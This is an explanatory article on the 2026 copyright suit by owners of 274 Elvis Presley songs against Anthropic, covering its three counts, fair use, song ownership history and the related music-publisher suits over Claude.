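# The lawsuit by owners of 274 Elvis Presley songs against Anthropic

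## What the lawsuit claims and the law it rests on

*ABG EPE IP LLC et al. v. Anthropic PBC* is a copyright lawsuit over 274 songs that Elvis Presley recorded. Seven plaintiffs (companies, trusts and one individual) filed it on October 23, 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, as case number 5:26-cv-12473. They say they own or control rights in the songs. The defendant, Anthropic, is the San Francisco company that develops Claude, a family of AI language models.

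The song owners accuse Anthropic of copying the lyrics to train Claude and of keeping the copies. *Elvis song owners' complaint against Anthropic is now public* (2026), a summary from PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright cases against AI companies, describes two ways they say Anthropic got the lyrics. The company allegedly scraped lyrics from the web into a permanent central library and downloaded pirated books containing them from Library Genesis, a website that offers such books free. The song owners also say that Claude still produces near-copies of the songs despite filters and training meant to prevent this.

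The owners seek up to $41.1 million for infringement and about $48.6 million in all. They also want an injunction, a court order to stop the alleged infringement. *Elvis Presley’s songs put Claude’s training under legal scrutiny* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they also request an accounting of the training materials and the impoundment or destruction of unauthorized copies, which could affect datasets and model infrastructure.

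### The three counts

Each legal claim in a complaint is called a count and has its own test. Count I is direct copyright infringement. Copyright gives an owner exclusive rights in a work, including the rights to copy it, distribute it and make new versions of it, called derivative works. A plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression from the work. It does not have to prove intent, although willful infringement raises the maximum award.

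Direct infringement means that the defendant did the copying itself. In an earlier lawsuit over lyrics, filed in October 2023 (the first Concord suit), the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO accused Anthropic of both direct and secondary infringement. Secondary infringement would make Anthropic liable for copying by Claude's users. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's case note *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2025) records both claims. The Presley complaint does not claim secondary infringement, so if a user asks Claude for a lyric and gets one, the song owners have to persuade the court that Anthropic, and not only the user, made that copy.

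Count II rests on section 1201 of the copyright title of the US Code, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The section forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. The song owners point to logins, paywalls, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs) and similar barriers on licensed lyrics sites and streaming services. Because the violation is getting past the barrier, a ruling that Anthropic could lawfully copy the lyrics would not automatically defeat this count.

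Count III alleges that Anthropic violated section 1202 by removing copyright management information from the song owners' lyrics. This information identifies a work and includes details such as its title, writers and publisher. The owners must show that Anthropic removed it intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. Claims of this kind often fail on the first attempt. In the first Concord suit, the court dismissed the publishers' initial version but let them file another.

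### A composition and its recordings

All three counts concern compositions, which are the music and words of songs as written. A recorded performance of a composition is a sound recording, which is a separate piece of property and often belongs to somebody else. For example, Otis Blackwell wrote "Don't Be Cruel", and Presley recorded it in 1956 for the label RCA. The band Cheap Trick made another sound recording of the same composition in 1988. A company that wants to print the song's words on a poster needs permission only from the composition's owner, but a film producer who wants Presley's performance on a soundtrack needs permission for both the composition and the recording.

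A chatbot that handles only text can therefore infringe a song copyright, as Popular AI points out. The song owners brought no claim over recordings or over Presley's voice or likeness. State law protects voice and likeness through the right of publicity, and Tennessee strengthened its protection for voices in 2024 with the ELVIS Act.

Some press coverage blurred the distinction between compositions and recordings. World IP Review's *Elvis Presley rightsholders claim Anthropic copied “iconic” collection* refers to "274 Elvis tracks". Kreps (2026), in *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission*, describes the plaintiffs as the owners of Presley's music and puts their demand at $150,000 "per infringed track". A track is a recording, but damages in this case would be counted per composition. Presley's 1956 single of "Don't Be Cruel" and the live version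 on his 1972 Madison Square Garden album are two tracks of the same composition, so they would count once.

Different companies can own Presley's recordings, the compositions he recorded and the right to license his name, and a single composition can have several co-owners. *Elvis Presley's estate is suing Anthropic over copyright infringement* (Dent, 2026) names the estate as the plaintiff, but the first-named plaintiff is a subsidiary of Authentic Brands Group, a brand-licensing company, and six other plaintiffs are suing alongside it. Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* accurately describes the plaintiffs as owners of copyrights in 274 songs that Presley recorded. Other people wrote most of those songs.

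### Where copies arise when a company trains a model

A language model is trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a stretch of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can write fluent prose on most subjects. It may also be able to closely reproduce some passages from its training text, which researchers call memorization.

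Each stage of this work can produce copies of a lyric. The developer first collects text. Its crawler may download a lyrics page, or its staff may download a ready-made dataset or a pirated book, and each download puts a copy on the company's servers. Count II is about collection because this is when the developer encounters barriers such as paywalls. The developer may then store the text for a single training run or keep it indefinitely for future use. Engineers also clean the text by deleting duplicates, menus and page footers, and they save the result as a new file. Cleaning can remove a songwriter's credit, so this step matters to Count III. Training produces more copies because the machines load the text into memory in batches. BMG's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), from another publisher's case against Anthropic, alleges copying during collection, cleaning and training.

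The last stage is output, when the model replies to a user's request with text that may match all or part of a protected lyric. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) covers copying in both the training text and the text that Claude returns.

It is harder to say whether the finished model is itself a copy. The song owners allege that every new version of Claude contains unauthorized copies of their works. Popular AI objects that nobody can treat a model's weights as ordinary text files containing lyrics, and that the allegation needs technical evidence as well as legal analysis. That seems right. A model that can recite one chorus word for word must hold the information in some form, but a court could infer little from this about the other 273 songs.

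The stages matter because a judge can rule differently on different copies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated books and keeping them indefinitely in a central library was not.

### Fair use

Fair use is a defense that permits some copying without a license. Quoting a novel in a review is a familiar example. The defendant has the burden of proving it, and the court weighs four factors, which section 107 of the copyright title lists:

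1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Creative works get stronger protection than factual ones.
3. The amount and substantiality of the portion used, in relation to the whole work.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh the four factors together, so a defendant can win without prevailing on all of them. Under the first, courts ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's. The more transformative the use, the more this factor favors the defendant. Fair use is a defense to infringement, so it applies directly to Count I, while the other two counts depend largely on the separate terms of sections 1201 and 1202.

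### From complaint to trial

A federal civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which gives the plaintiff's version of the facts and lists the laws the defendant allegedly broke. The allegations are untested at that point. The defendant can file an answer, admitting or denying each allegation and raising defenses, or a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff has no valid claim. To decide that motion, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and considers whether they support a plausible claim.

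A dismissal at this stage is often temporary. On November 4, 2026, a California federal judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs. The judge told the publishers they could amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

Claims that survive go on to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. This is probably the most valuable part of the process for the song owners, since Anthropic holds the records of what it downloaded and what it trained on. Their complaint has to rely on allegations made "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes them but does not know them first-hand. Lawyers use the phrase properly when they have grounds for an allegation and expect discovery to supply the proof. As Popular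 AI notes, the list of 274 compositions identifies the copyrights the song owners are asserting but does not show that each lyric was in Claude's training data.

After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge grants it if the material facts are undisputed and the law favors the side asking. Courts often decide fair use at this stage, because the parties may agree on what the defendant did and disagree only about whether the law permits it. The publishers in the first Concord suit asked for summary judgment on March 23, 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale* reports that they asked the judge to find that Anthropic had infringed and to reject its fair use defense.

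At a hearing on October 30, a week after the Presley filing, the judge in the publishers' case called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery". According to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she was also frustrated that she could not get clear answers about the categories of Claude's output in dispute. Her remarks are not a ruling, and judges press both sides at hearings.

Any issues that summary judgment leaves open go to trial, where a jury may decide the disputed facts and set damages. The losing side can then appeal. Many cases settle well before that. The first Concord suit took about two and a half years to go from the complaint to the publishers' motion for summary judgment, so the Presley case could easily run to 2029 unless the parties settle or the other cases shorten it.

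### Where the case stands

The Presley case is at the first of these stages. Anthropic had not answered the complaint as of October 28, 2026, according to PayAuthors. An earlier PayAuthors article, *Elvis Presley's rights holders sue Anthropic over 274 songs* (2026), reports that the company told NBC News it disagrees with the claims and will defend the case. The lack of an early answer means little, because a defendant normally has 21 days to respond after formal delivery of the complaint, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request to skip formal delivery if the defendant agrees, and courts readily grant extensions.

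Early reports of the suit do not name a judge. The case number starts with a 5, for the court's San Jose division, but the court assigns copyright cases to judges across the district, and the number can change. For instance, the case number on the cover of BMG's complaint starts with a 5, but the one in the court's stamp on the same pages starts with a 3, for San Francisco.

Which judge hears the case could matter a good deal. Under the court's local rules, a party that knows of an earlier, related case must notify the court, and the judge with the earliest case decides whether the two are related. The first Concord suit is the earliest of the lyrics suits over Claude. If its judge found the Presley case related, that judge would ordinarily hear it too, and already knows the dispute over lyrics and fair use in detail.

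## Who owns the 274 songs

The song owners have to prove that at least one of them holds an exclusive right in each song on their list. Most of those rights probably go back to publishing companies that Presley owned jointly with two Austrian-born brothers, Julian and Jean Aberbach. The main transfers since then are fairly clear, but it isn't clear what share of each song each plaintiff holds today.

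### The seven plaintiffs

The first-named plaintiff, ABG EPE IP LLC, is the Authentic Brands Group unit for Presley's rights. EPE stands for Elvis Presley Enterprises, which used to manage those rights for his family. Sony owns most of Presley's recordings, and other publishers own many of the songs he sang, so Kreps's description of Authentic as the group that controls Presley's music is too broad. Direct Input Music Magazine's *Elvis Presley’s Music Owners Sue Anthropic in $41 Million AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) credits Authentic with "a large share of his song catalog", which fits better with there being six other plaintiffs.

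PayAuthors names the other plaintiffs as the publishers Raleigh Music Publishing and Abilene Music, Jason Simeon Aberbach, and trusts of the Aberbach family and of Luigi Creatore. Four of the seven plaintiffs are companies or individuals, so the other three must be trusts. Creatore co-wrote "Can't Help Falling in Love", and the Aberbach plaintiffs share the brothers' surname.

Abilene Music has long been connected with George David Weiss, who co-wrote "Can't Help Falling in Love". It was the lead plaintiff in a New York case, decided in 2003, over "What a Wonderful World", which Weiss wrote with Bob Thiele. It also held rights in "The Lion Sleeps Tonight", whose English lyrics Weiss wrote with Creatore and Hugo Peretti.

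Raleigh's role is the least clear. On November 6, 2026, Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders sued Suno, a company whose AI generates music. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports that a second group in that case, the "Raleigh plaintiffs", exclusively controls the rights to hundreds of songs. The two groups are suing over 859 works in total, and nothing suggests that Presley recorded them all. In the Anthropic case, Raleigh may own shares of Presley songs itself, or it may manage them for the trusts. The difference could affect its right to sue.

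### Hill and Range and Presley's publishing companies

The Aberbachs and two partners incorporated Hill and Range, a music publisher, in New York in December 1944. A music publisher acquires songs from their writers, finds singers for them and shares the income with the writers. Hill and Range did well in country music. Around the time Presley signed with the label RCA in November 1955, the firm arranged to publish his new material through a company called Elvis Presley Music. A sister company, Gladys Music, was named after Presley's mother. Presley owned half of each company, and the Aberbachs' side owned the other half.

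The brothers' cousin Freddy Bienstock selected songs to offer Presley. Writers who wanted him to record one generally had to let a joint company publish it and give up a third of their usual royalties. If a song earned $100 in publishing income, split equally between publisher and writers, Presley's half of the publisher's share would be $25. If he also received the entire third the writers gave up, he would get about $17 more, for a total of roughly $42.

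Writers usually accepted because Presley's records sold so well. Dolly Parton famously refused in 1974, when Presley's manager, Tom Parker, asked for half the publishing rights to "I Will Always Love You", and Presley never recorded the song. He did record many songs whose rights outside publishers kept, such as "Heartbreak Hotel", which belonged to Tree Publishing in Nashville. By most counts he recorded more than 600 songs, so the 274 in this case are less than half of the total.

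### How Authentic acquired its share

After Presley died in 1977, his interests passed to his estate and eventually to his daughter, Lisa Marie. In 2005 the entertainment company CKX bought 85% of Elvis Presley Enterprises, while a family trust kept the other 15% and the Graceland mansion. Authentic bought the business from CKX's successor in November 2013. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic sued for allegedly stealing from The King* describes Authentic as a company that bought a dead artist's intellectual property. The purchase could give Authentic only what the seller owned, which for the songs would have been Presley's interest in the joint companies' catalogs, plus any shares his estate or its successors had added.

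The Aberbachs' half is harder to trace because the brothers sold most of Hill and Range in the 1970s. Hill and Range is now part of Warner Chappell Music, which is suing Anthropic in a different case. Although their family founded the firm, the Aberbach plaintiffs need to show that the family kept some Presley songs out of the sale or acquired rights in them separately. The brothers bought rights to at least one of the songs in 1983.

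In April 2022, Authentic appointed Universal Music Publishing Group to administer the Presley song catalog worldwide. An administrator licenses songs and collects the income for a fee, usually without owning them. Universal is a plaintiff in the first Concord suit but not in this one. Without the contract, it is impossible to tell whether Universal received any exclusive rights or whether the arrangement was still running in October 2026.

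### How long the copyrights last, and who can take them back

Most of the songs are still under copyright despite their age. A song published in the 1950s or 1960s received a first term of 28 years and could then receive a second, called the renewal term. Congress has lengthened the renewal term to 67 years, for a total of 95. "Don't Be Cruel", from 1956, is therefore protected until the end of 2051, and "Can't Help Falling in Love", from 1961, until the end of 2056.

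A song published before 1964 stayed under copyright only if the person entitled to the renewal applied during the 28th year of copyright. Otherwise, it entered the public domain permanently. Congress later made renewal automatic, but only for songs published from 1964 onward. Publishers rarely failed to renew hits, but a list of 274 songs will also include minor numbers from Presley's films, for which a missed renewal is more plausible.

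Renewal could also change who owned a song. A writer could sell the renewal term in advance, but if the writer died before renewal, the right went to the surviving spouse and children, and the buyer didn't get the renewal term unless the spouse and children had also signed.

Section 304 of the Copyright Act of 1976 lets writers and their heirs recover rights by ending a transfer of the renewal term that the writer made before 1978. The termination must take effect in a five-year window that opens 56 years after the copyright began, and they must give the current owner between two and ten years' notice. The window for "Don't Be Cruel" ran from 2012 to 2017. The window for "A Little Less Conversation", which Mac Davis and Billy Strange wrote and Presley released in 1968, runs from 2024 to 2029, so the writers' heirs could still give notice while this lawsuit is pending. Termination returns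 only the US rights and is not available for work made for hire, such as a song that a writer created as an employee.

A plaintiff that lost its rights through termination can still sue over copying that took place while it owned them. But it would need to show when Anthropic copied the lyrics, and the family would own any claim over copying after the termination.

### "Can't Help Falling in Love"

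Peretti, Creatore and Weiss wrote "Can't Help Falling in Love" for Presley's 1961 film *Blue Hawaii*, and Gladys Music published it. They took most of the melody from "Plaisir d'amour", a French love song that Jean-Paul-Égide Martini composed in 1784. Anyone may use that tune, so the copyright covers only the English lyrics and whatever music the three writers added. This limit would matter in a dispute over the melody, but it hardly weakens a claim about the lyrics, which are not a translation of the French.

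Co-authors own equal shares unless they agree otherwise, which would give each writer a third. In 1983 Peretti, his wife and his daughters signed their interests in the renewal term over to Julian and Jean Aberbach. Peretti died in 1986, before the renewal was due in 1989, so the right to renew went to his family. The assignment still held because they had signed it too.

The family later tried to end that deal under section 203, which allows termination of transfers an author made in 1978 or later, generally after 35 years. In *Acuti v. Authentic Brands Group* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against them, reasoning that Peretti's wife and daughters had made the relevant transfer and that section 203 covers only transfers by the author.

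| Writer | Position when the renewal fell due in 1989 | Plaintiff likely to hold the share today |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo Peretti | Died in 1986; his family had already signed their rights over to the Aberbachs | ABG EPE IP, the Aberbach plaintiffs, or both |
| Luigi Creatore | Alive (died in 2015) | The Creatore trust, at least in part |
| George David Weiss | Alive (died in 2010) | Abilene Music, at least in part |

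The last column is an inference from the plaintiffs' names and from the *Acuti* case. If Creatore and Weiss had sold their renewal rights to Gladys Music in 1961, that company's successors would hold those two shares, unless the writers' families took them back between 2017 and 2022. Either way, the plaintiffs probably have a strong claim to this song, because they include every likely holder.

### "Don't Be Cruel"

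Presley took no writing credit on "Can't Help Falling in Love". He shares the credit for "Don't Be Cruel" with Otis Blackwell, who wrote the song alone but agreed to list Presley as co-writer so that he would record it. They share the credit for "All Shook Up" for much the same reason.

The credit affects ownership as well as royalties. Under copyright law, an author is someone who contributes original expression, and a contract cannot make anyone else an author. When the renewal of "Don't Be Cruel" came due in 1984, Presley had been dead for seven years. If he was a co-author, his renewal right belonged to his daughter. If he was not, the entire right belonged to Blackwell, and Authentic would need a written transfer that traces back to Blackwell.

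I would not expect this to rescue Anthropic.

The copyright registration is presumptive evidence of what it records, and nobody appears to have contested the shared credit in court during Blackwell's lifetime. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court hearing this case, is reluctant to let an accused infringer rely on missing paperwork when the two parties to a deal agree about the deal. A more serious complication is that Blackwell's heirs, who are not among the named plaintiffs, may now own his share if they ended his transfer between 2012 and 2017.

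### Who is allowed to sue

Section 501 of the Copyright Act lets the "legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right" sue over infringement of that right. The owner of a whole copyright qualifies, as does a company with an exclusive license to reproduce the lyrics. A beneficial owner is typically a songwriter who gave up the copyright in return for royalties. A nonexclusive licensee cannot sue, and neither can a company that received only the right to sue.

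Popular AI reports that the plaintiffs say they "own or control" the rights. Ownership is the safer basis for suing. If Raleigh only collects income for the trusts, it may have no claim of its own, although the trusts could still sue.

One co-owner of a song can sue without the others, though the judge may order that the others receive notice or join the case. But in *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School Vocal Music Association* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that a licensing company could not sue over three songs because it had obtained its rights from some co-owners without the consent of the rest. Anthropic could use that ruling against any plaintiff that holds a license rather than an ownership share.

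In a case that record labels brought over recordings, the AI company Suno pointed out that the owners of the composition "Johnny B. Goode" were not plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits*. That objection would be weaker here, because these plaintiffs claim the compositions themselves and one co-owner per song is enough to sue.

Each co-owner of a song may also grant a nonexclusive license without asking the others, as long as it shares the profits. If Anthropic reached a licensing deal with another co-owner of a Presley song, its future use of the lyrics could become lawful even if the plaintiffs objected. The deal might not end claims over past copying. The Second Circuit held in *Davis v. Blige* (2007) that one co-owner cannot defeat another's claim by licensing past infringement, but that decision does not bind a California court.

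### The missing list of songs

The complete list of 274 works was not on the free public docket in late October 2026. PayAuthors links to a 28-page copy of the complaint. Direct Input Music Magazine names nine of the songs. Seven are pop songs from Presley's career, including "Return to Sender" and "If You Think I Don't Need You". The other two, "Farther Along" and "Run On", are gospel songs that were in circulation before he became famous.

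Presley recorded both for his 1967 album *How Great Thou Art*. A publisher can own a new arrangement of a traditional song, or new verses, but not the old words. If the claim to "Run On" covers only a musical arrangement, then a model that reproduces the traditional lyrics has not copied anything the song owners own. The list may contain more songs like these, since Presley recorded a lot of gospel.

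Anyone with the full list could check much of the ownership history. The Copyright Office's online catalog covers renewals filed since 1978, including those for any song first published during Presley's recording career. A termination takes effect only if the family records its notice with the office, so those notices should be in the catalog too. The catalog may not include the private contracts that divide a song among its current owners, so Anthropic will probably have to ask for them in discovery.

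The list would also show any overlap with the other lawsuits. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) notes that divided rights can expose an AI company to several suits over the same song. Warner Chappell is the most likely source of overlap because it now owns the old Hill and Range catalog. If it and the Presley plaintiffs each hold part of a song, Anthropic could face claims over the same lyric in two cases. The law allows only one statutory award per work, but that limit applies within each case.

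## The other music-publisher lawsuits over Claude

The Presley case is at least the seventh lawsuit that owners of compositions have brought against Anthropic over Claude. In their complaint, the song owners count at least six such suits already pending in the Northern District of California. Universal, Concord and ABKCO together filed two of the six, BMG, Round Hill and Reservoir each filed one, and Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell jointly filed the other.

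There are so many lawsuits because the music publishers have each sued over their own catalogs. Authors instead brought *Bartz* as a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position.

### The suits in order

Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued first, on October 18, 2023, over 499 works. They filed in Nashville, where Concord is based, and named Anthropic as the only defendant. The Tennessee court found it had no jurisdiction over Anthropic and transferred the case to California. The California court opened its file on June 26, 2024, according to Justia's docket listing, *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2024). Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose now has the case.

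The same publishers filed the second Concord suit on January 28, 2026. Their complaint lists 714 works from pirated books that Anthropic allegedly downloaded and, separately, 20,517 works that it allegedly copied in training newer versions of Claude and in their output. The publishers want more than $3 billion, according to *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026). That is close to the legal maximum, which is about $3.18 billion if no song is on both lists (21,231 works at $150,000 each).

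BMG followed on March 17, 2026, with 493 works. BMG named only Anthropic, and some of its songs are also in the Concord suits.

Round Hill Music sued Anthropic on August 17. The company and its affiliates say they own or control 14,364 compositions, and they listed 500 of them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill sues Suno and Anthropic for up to $1bn apiece*. Round Hill says that damages could exceed $1 billion and that it does not intend to settle. The 500 listed songs could bring at most $75 million, so Round Hill would need the maximum award on more than 6,000 others to reach $1 billion. It also wants the court to impound Claude's model weights, as Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill's Suno and Anthropic lawsuits* reports.

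Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued on August 28 over what they call "tens of thousands" of compositions. Their law firm, Oppenheim + Zebrak, also represents the Concord publishers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Hong that the firm was "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts". The allegations are similar, but Sony and Warner Chappell could not have recovered anything for their own songs in a competitor's case.

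Reservoir sued Anthropic on October 21, two days before the owners of the Presley songs did, and brought the same three counts. PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026) lists Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and Madonna among the artists involved. PayAuthors notes that Richard Busch, who represents the owners of the Presley songs, also filed the Round Hill and Reservoir suits.

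Figures marked with an asterisk in the table are calculated by multiplying the number of listed works by $150,000, the most a court can award per work for willful infringement. They exclude any separate award for removing credits or bypassing access barriers. The last column gives each case's status in early November 2026, or the latest known before then.

| Suit and filing date | Works | Defendants | Main claims | Most sought | Judge | Status |
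|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Concord, Oct. 18, 2023 | 499 | Anthropic | Direct infringement; removed credits | About $75 million* | Lee | Summary judgment argued in October |
| Second Concord, Jan. 28, 2026 | 21,231 | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | Direct and contributory infringement; removed credits | More than $3 billion | Lee | Some claims dismissed on November 4, with leave to amend |
| BMG, Mar. 17, 2026 | 493 | Anthropic | Direct infringement; removed credits | About $74 million* | Lee | Motion to dismiss some claims pending |
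| Round Hill, Aug. 17, 2026 | 500 listed, of 14,364 | Anthropic | Copyright infringement | Possibly more than $1 billion | Not known | Pending |
| Sony and Warner Chappell, Aug. 28, 2026 | Tens of thousands | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | Copyright infringement; removed credits | Billions of dollars | Not known | Pending |
| Reservoir, Oct. 21, 2026 | 853 | Anthropic | Direct infringement; access barriers; removed credits | About $128 million* | Not known | No response from Anthropic yet |
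| Presley, Oct. 23, 2026 | 274 | Anthropic | Direct infringement; access barriers; removed credits | About $48.6 million | Not known | No response from Anthropic yet |

### Why there are two Concord suits

The second Concord suit grew out of evidence in *Bartz*, the book authors' case, which showed that Anthropic had used BitTorrent to download millions of pirated books. People who download a file through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, usually upload pieces of it to other users at the same time, so a copyright owner can complain of unlawful distribution as well as copying. The publishers say that hundreds of the books, such as songbooks and sheet music collections, contain their songs, and that they learned of the torrenting only in July 2025, from a ruling in *Bartz*.

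On August 11, 2025, the publishers asked to add torrenting claims to the first suit, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). Anthropic objected that this would "fundamentally transform" the case at a late stage, and that the publishers could have uncovered the torrenting through ordinary discovery. The publishers answered that they would have to file a separate case if the court refused, as Bloomberg Law's *Music Firms Threaten Anthropic With New Suit Including Piracy Claim* (2025) reported that September.

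On October 8, 2025, Judge Lee refused to let the publishers add the piracy claims. Her written order referred only to the reasons she had given at the hearing. Music Business Worldwide's *Piracy claims can't be added to music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic*, relying on a Bloomberg Law account of the hearing, reports that she faulted the publishers for failing to investigate the piracy. The timing probably didn't help them either, since fact discovery was due to close on October 21 and the original deadline had been in April. She gave both sides three more weeks, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II* (2025), a post on a blog that follows AI copyright cases.

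The refusal left some doubt about whether the publishers could ever sue over the torrenting, though it did not decide whether the torrenting was lawful. Two days later, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Does Concord Music now face claim preclusion on Anthropic's alleged bittorrenting* (2025) raised the possibility that claim preclusion would bar a new suit. Claim preclusion stops a party from bringing a second case over a claim that it raised, or could have raised, in an earlier one. It applies only after a final judgment in the earlier case. The first Concord suit had not reached one, but preclusion could still become an issue if that suit ends before the second. However, the publishers say Anthropic opposed the amendment by arguing that the torrenting was entirely unrelated to the first suit, which would make it awkward to argue later that both belong to a single claim.

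After the publishers sued again, Anthropic stressed how much the two cases had in common. It wanted Judge Lee to take the second suit as a related case, while the publishers took no firm position, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music, Anthropic debate court should relate 2d lawsuit* (2026). In March, Anthropic asked her to pause the second suit until the first was over, calling the two "substantially similar" in its *Motion to Stay* (2026). This is less of a reversal than it looks, because most of the second suit is about training and output, like the first.

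On April 24, 2026, Judge Lee rejected the request for an indefinite pause. She wrote in the *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the second suit raised claims and theories absent from the first, and that a long pause would probably delay an overall resolution.

A copyright owner has three years to sue, so it matters when the publishers learned of the torrenting. In the Ninth Circuit, the period normally begins when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have. The publishers say the torrenting began in 2021, so a claim over the earliest downloads would be too late if the period had begun with the downloads themselves. Under the discovery rule, their January 2026 complaint was in time even if they should have known of the torrenting when they first sued, in October 2023. The song owners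 sued in October 2026 and would need the same rule for any claim over the 2021 downloads.

### The claims against Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann

The second Concord suit and the Sony and Warner Chappell suit also name Amodei and Benjamin Mann, another of Anthropic's founders, as defendants. The publishers have to show that each man took part in the infringement, because running a company that infringes does not by itself make an executive liable.

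The second Concord complaint alleges that Mann used BitTorrent in June 2021 to download about five million pirated books from Library Genesis. The publishers say he discussed the plan with Amodei and other senior staff, and that Amodei approved it despite having called the site "sketchy". They rely on evidence that became public in *Bartz*.

If true, these allegations put the two men in different legal positions. Mann allegedly made the copies himself, which would be direct infringement. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*, Amodei's lawyers say the publishers allege "zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself". The lawyers argue that the allegations against him could support only contributory infringement, which means knowingly causing or helping someone else to infringe. Contributory infringement seems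 the better description of approving a colleague's downloads, and Amodei did not ask the judge to dismiss that claim.

Mann had to answer the publishers' latest complaint by August 17, 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee orders Anthropic's Benjamin Mann to answer Concord Music II complaint* (2026). Anthropic's own motion to dismiss challenged only the claims over Claude's output and the removal of credits, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). The dismissal on November 4 therefore should not have affected the contributory claim against Amodei or the claims over Anthropic's torrenting and training.

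The Concord publishers have also kept the contributory claim over torrenting in their second suit since the US Supreme Court narrowed liability for secondary infringement in 2026. The Court ruled for Cox Communications, an internet provider, in a case over its customers' music piracy. In April, the publishers moved to drop both secondary claims from their first suit. They later dropped the second suit's claim of vicarious infringement, which means profiting from infringement that one could have stopped, according to the music-business site AI Musicpreneur. The Cox decision probably threatens the contributory claim less because that claim concerns what Anthropic's leaders allegedly approved inside the company, not what customers did with its product.

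### How the Presley case differs

The song owners' suit lists the fewest works of the seven. It is also the only one in which the same artist recorded every song. The other plaintiffs drew on publishing catalogs that cover many performers.

Having only 274 songs should make the Presley case easier to manage than the second Concord suit, which involves 21,231 works. No court could examine the ownership and copying of that many works one at a time, so Judge Lee asked the parties in the Concord suit to consider starting with representative works, called bellwethers, and putting off the rest. In the Presley case, the parties could realistically check every song. That could also hurt the song owners, because Anthropic would have the chance to find each song with a lapsed copyright or a missing transfer, and each one removed would lower the maximum award by $150,000.

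The song owners appear to be suing only the company. They probably lose little by leaving out Amodei and Mann. The limit of one statutory award per work applies even when several defendants are jointly liable, so adding the founders would not multiply the damages, and the song owners' lawyers can still question both men as witnesses. Leaving them out also avoids a dispute like the one over Amodei's personal role. If discovery turns up a reason to add them, the song owners should move quickly, given what happened to the Concord publishers' request in October 2025.

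### What an earlier ruling would decide

The publishers' summary judgment motion in the first Concord suit covers all 499 works and both training and output, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Judge Lee's decision on it would not be binding in the Presley case, because a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other trial judges, or even the same judge in a different case. It would still be influential, particularly if she is also assigned the Presley case. A Ninth Circuit ruling on an appeal in one suit could settle a legal question for all seven.

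An earlier result could bind Anthropic through issue preclusion, which stops a party from reopening an issue it has already fought and lost. If Anthropic loses on an issue in the Concord suits, the song owners can ask their own judge to hold it to that result, a use of the rule that the Supreme Court allowed in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979). The owners would not be bound by an Anthropic win because they are not parties to those suits.

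The song owners would need a final judgment in which the same issue was decided and was necessary to the outcome. Summary judgment on part of a case is usually not enough. If the publishers settled before judgment, the song owners would probably have nothing to rely on. Their judge could also refuse on grounds of fairness. In *Parklane*, the Court said it might be unfair to hold a defendant to a loss if it had won on the same issue in another case. Anthropic would surely cite *Bartz*, where it won on training, though that case involved books rather than lyrics.

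Even if the publishers won completely, the song owners would still have to establish their rights in the 274 songs and show that Anthropic copied each lyric. The first Concord suit has no claim over access barriers, so a ruling in that suit cannot decide Count II. A ruling that training is fair use would not necessarily end the Presley case either, because the song owners also complain about pirated books and the central library.

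### The schedule ahead

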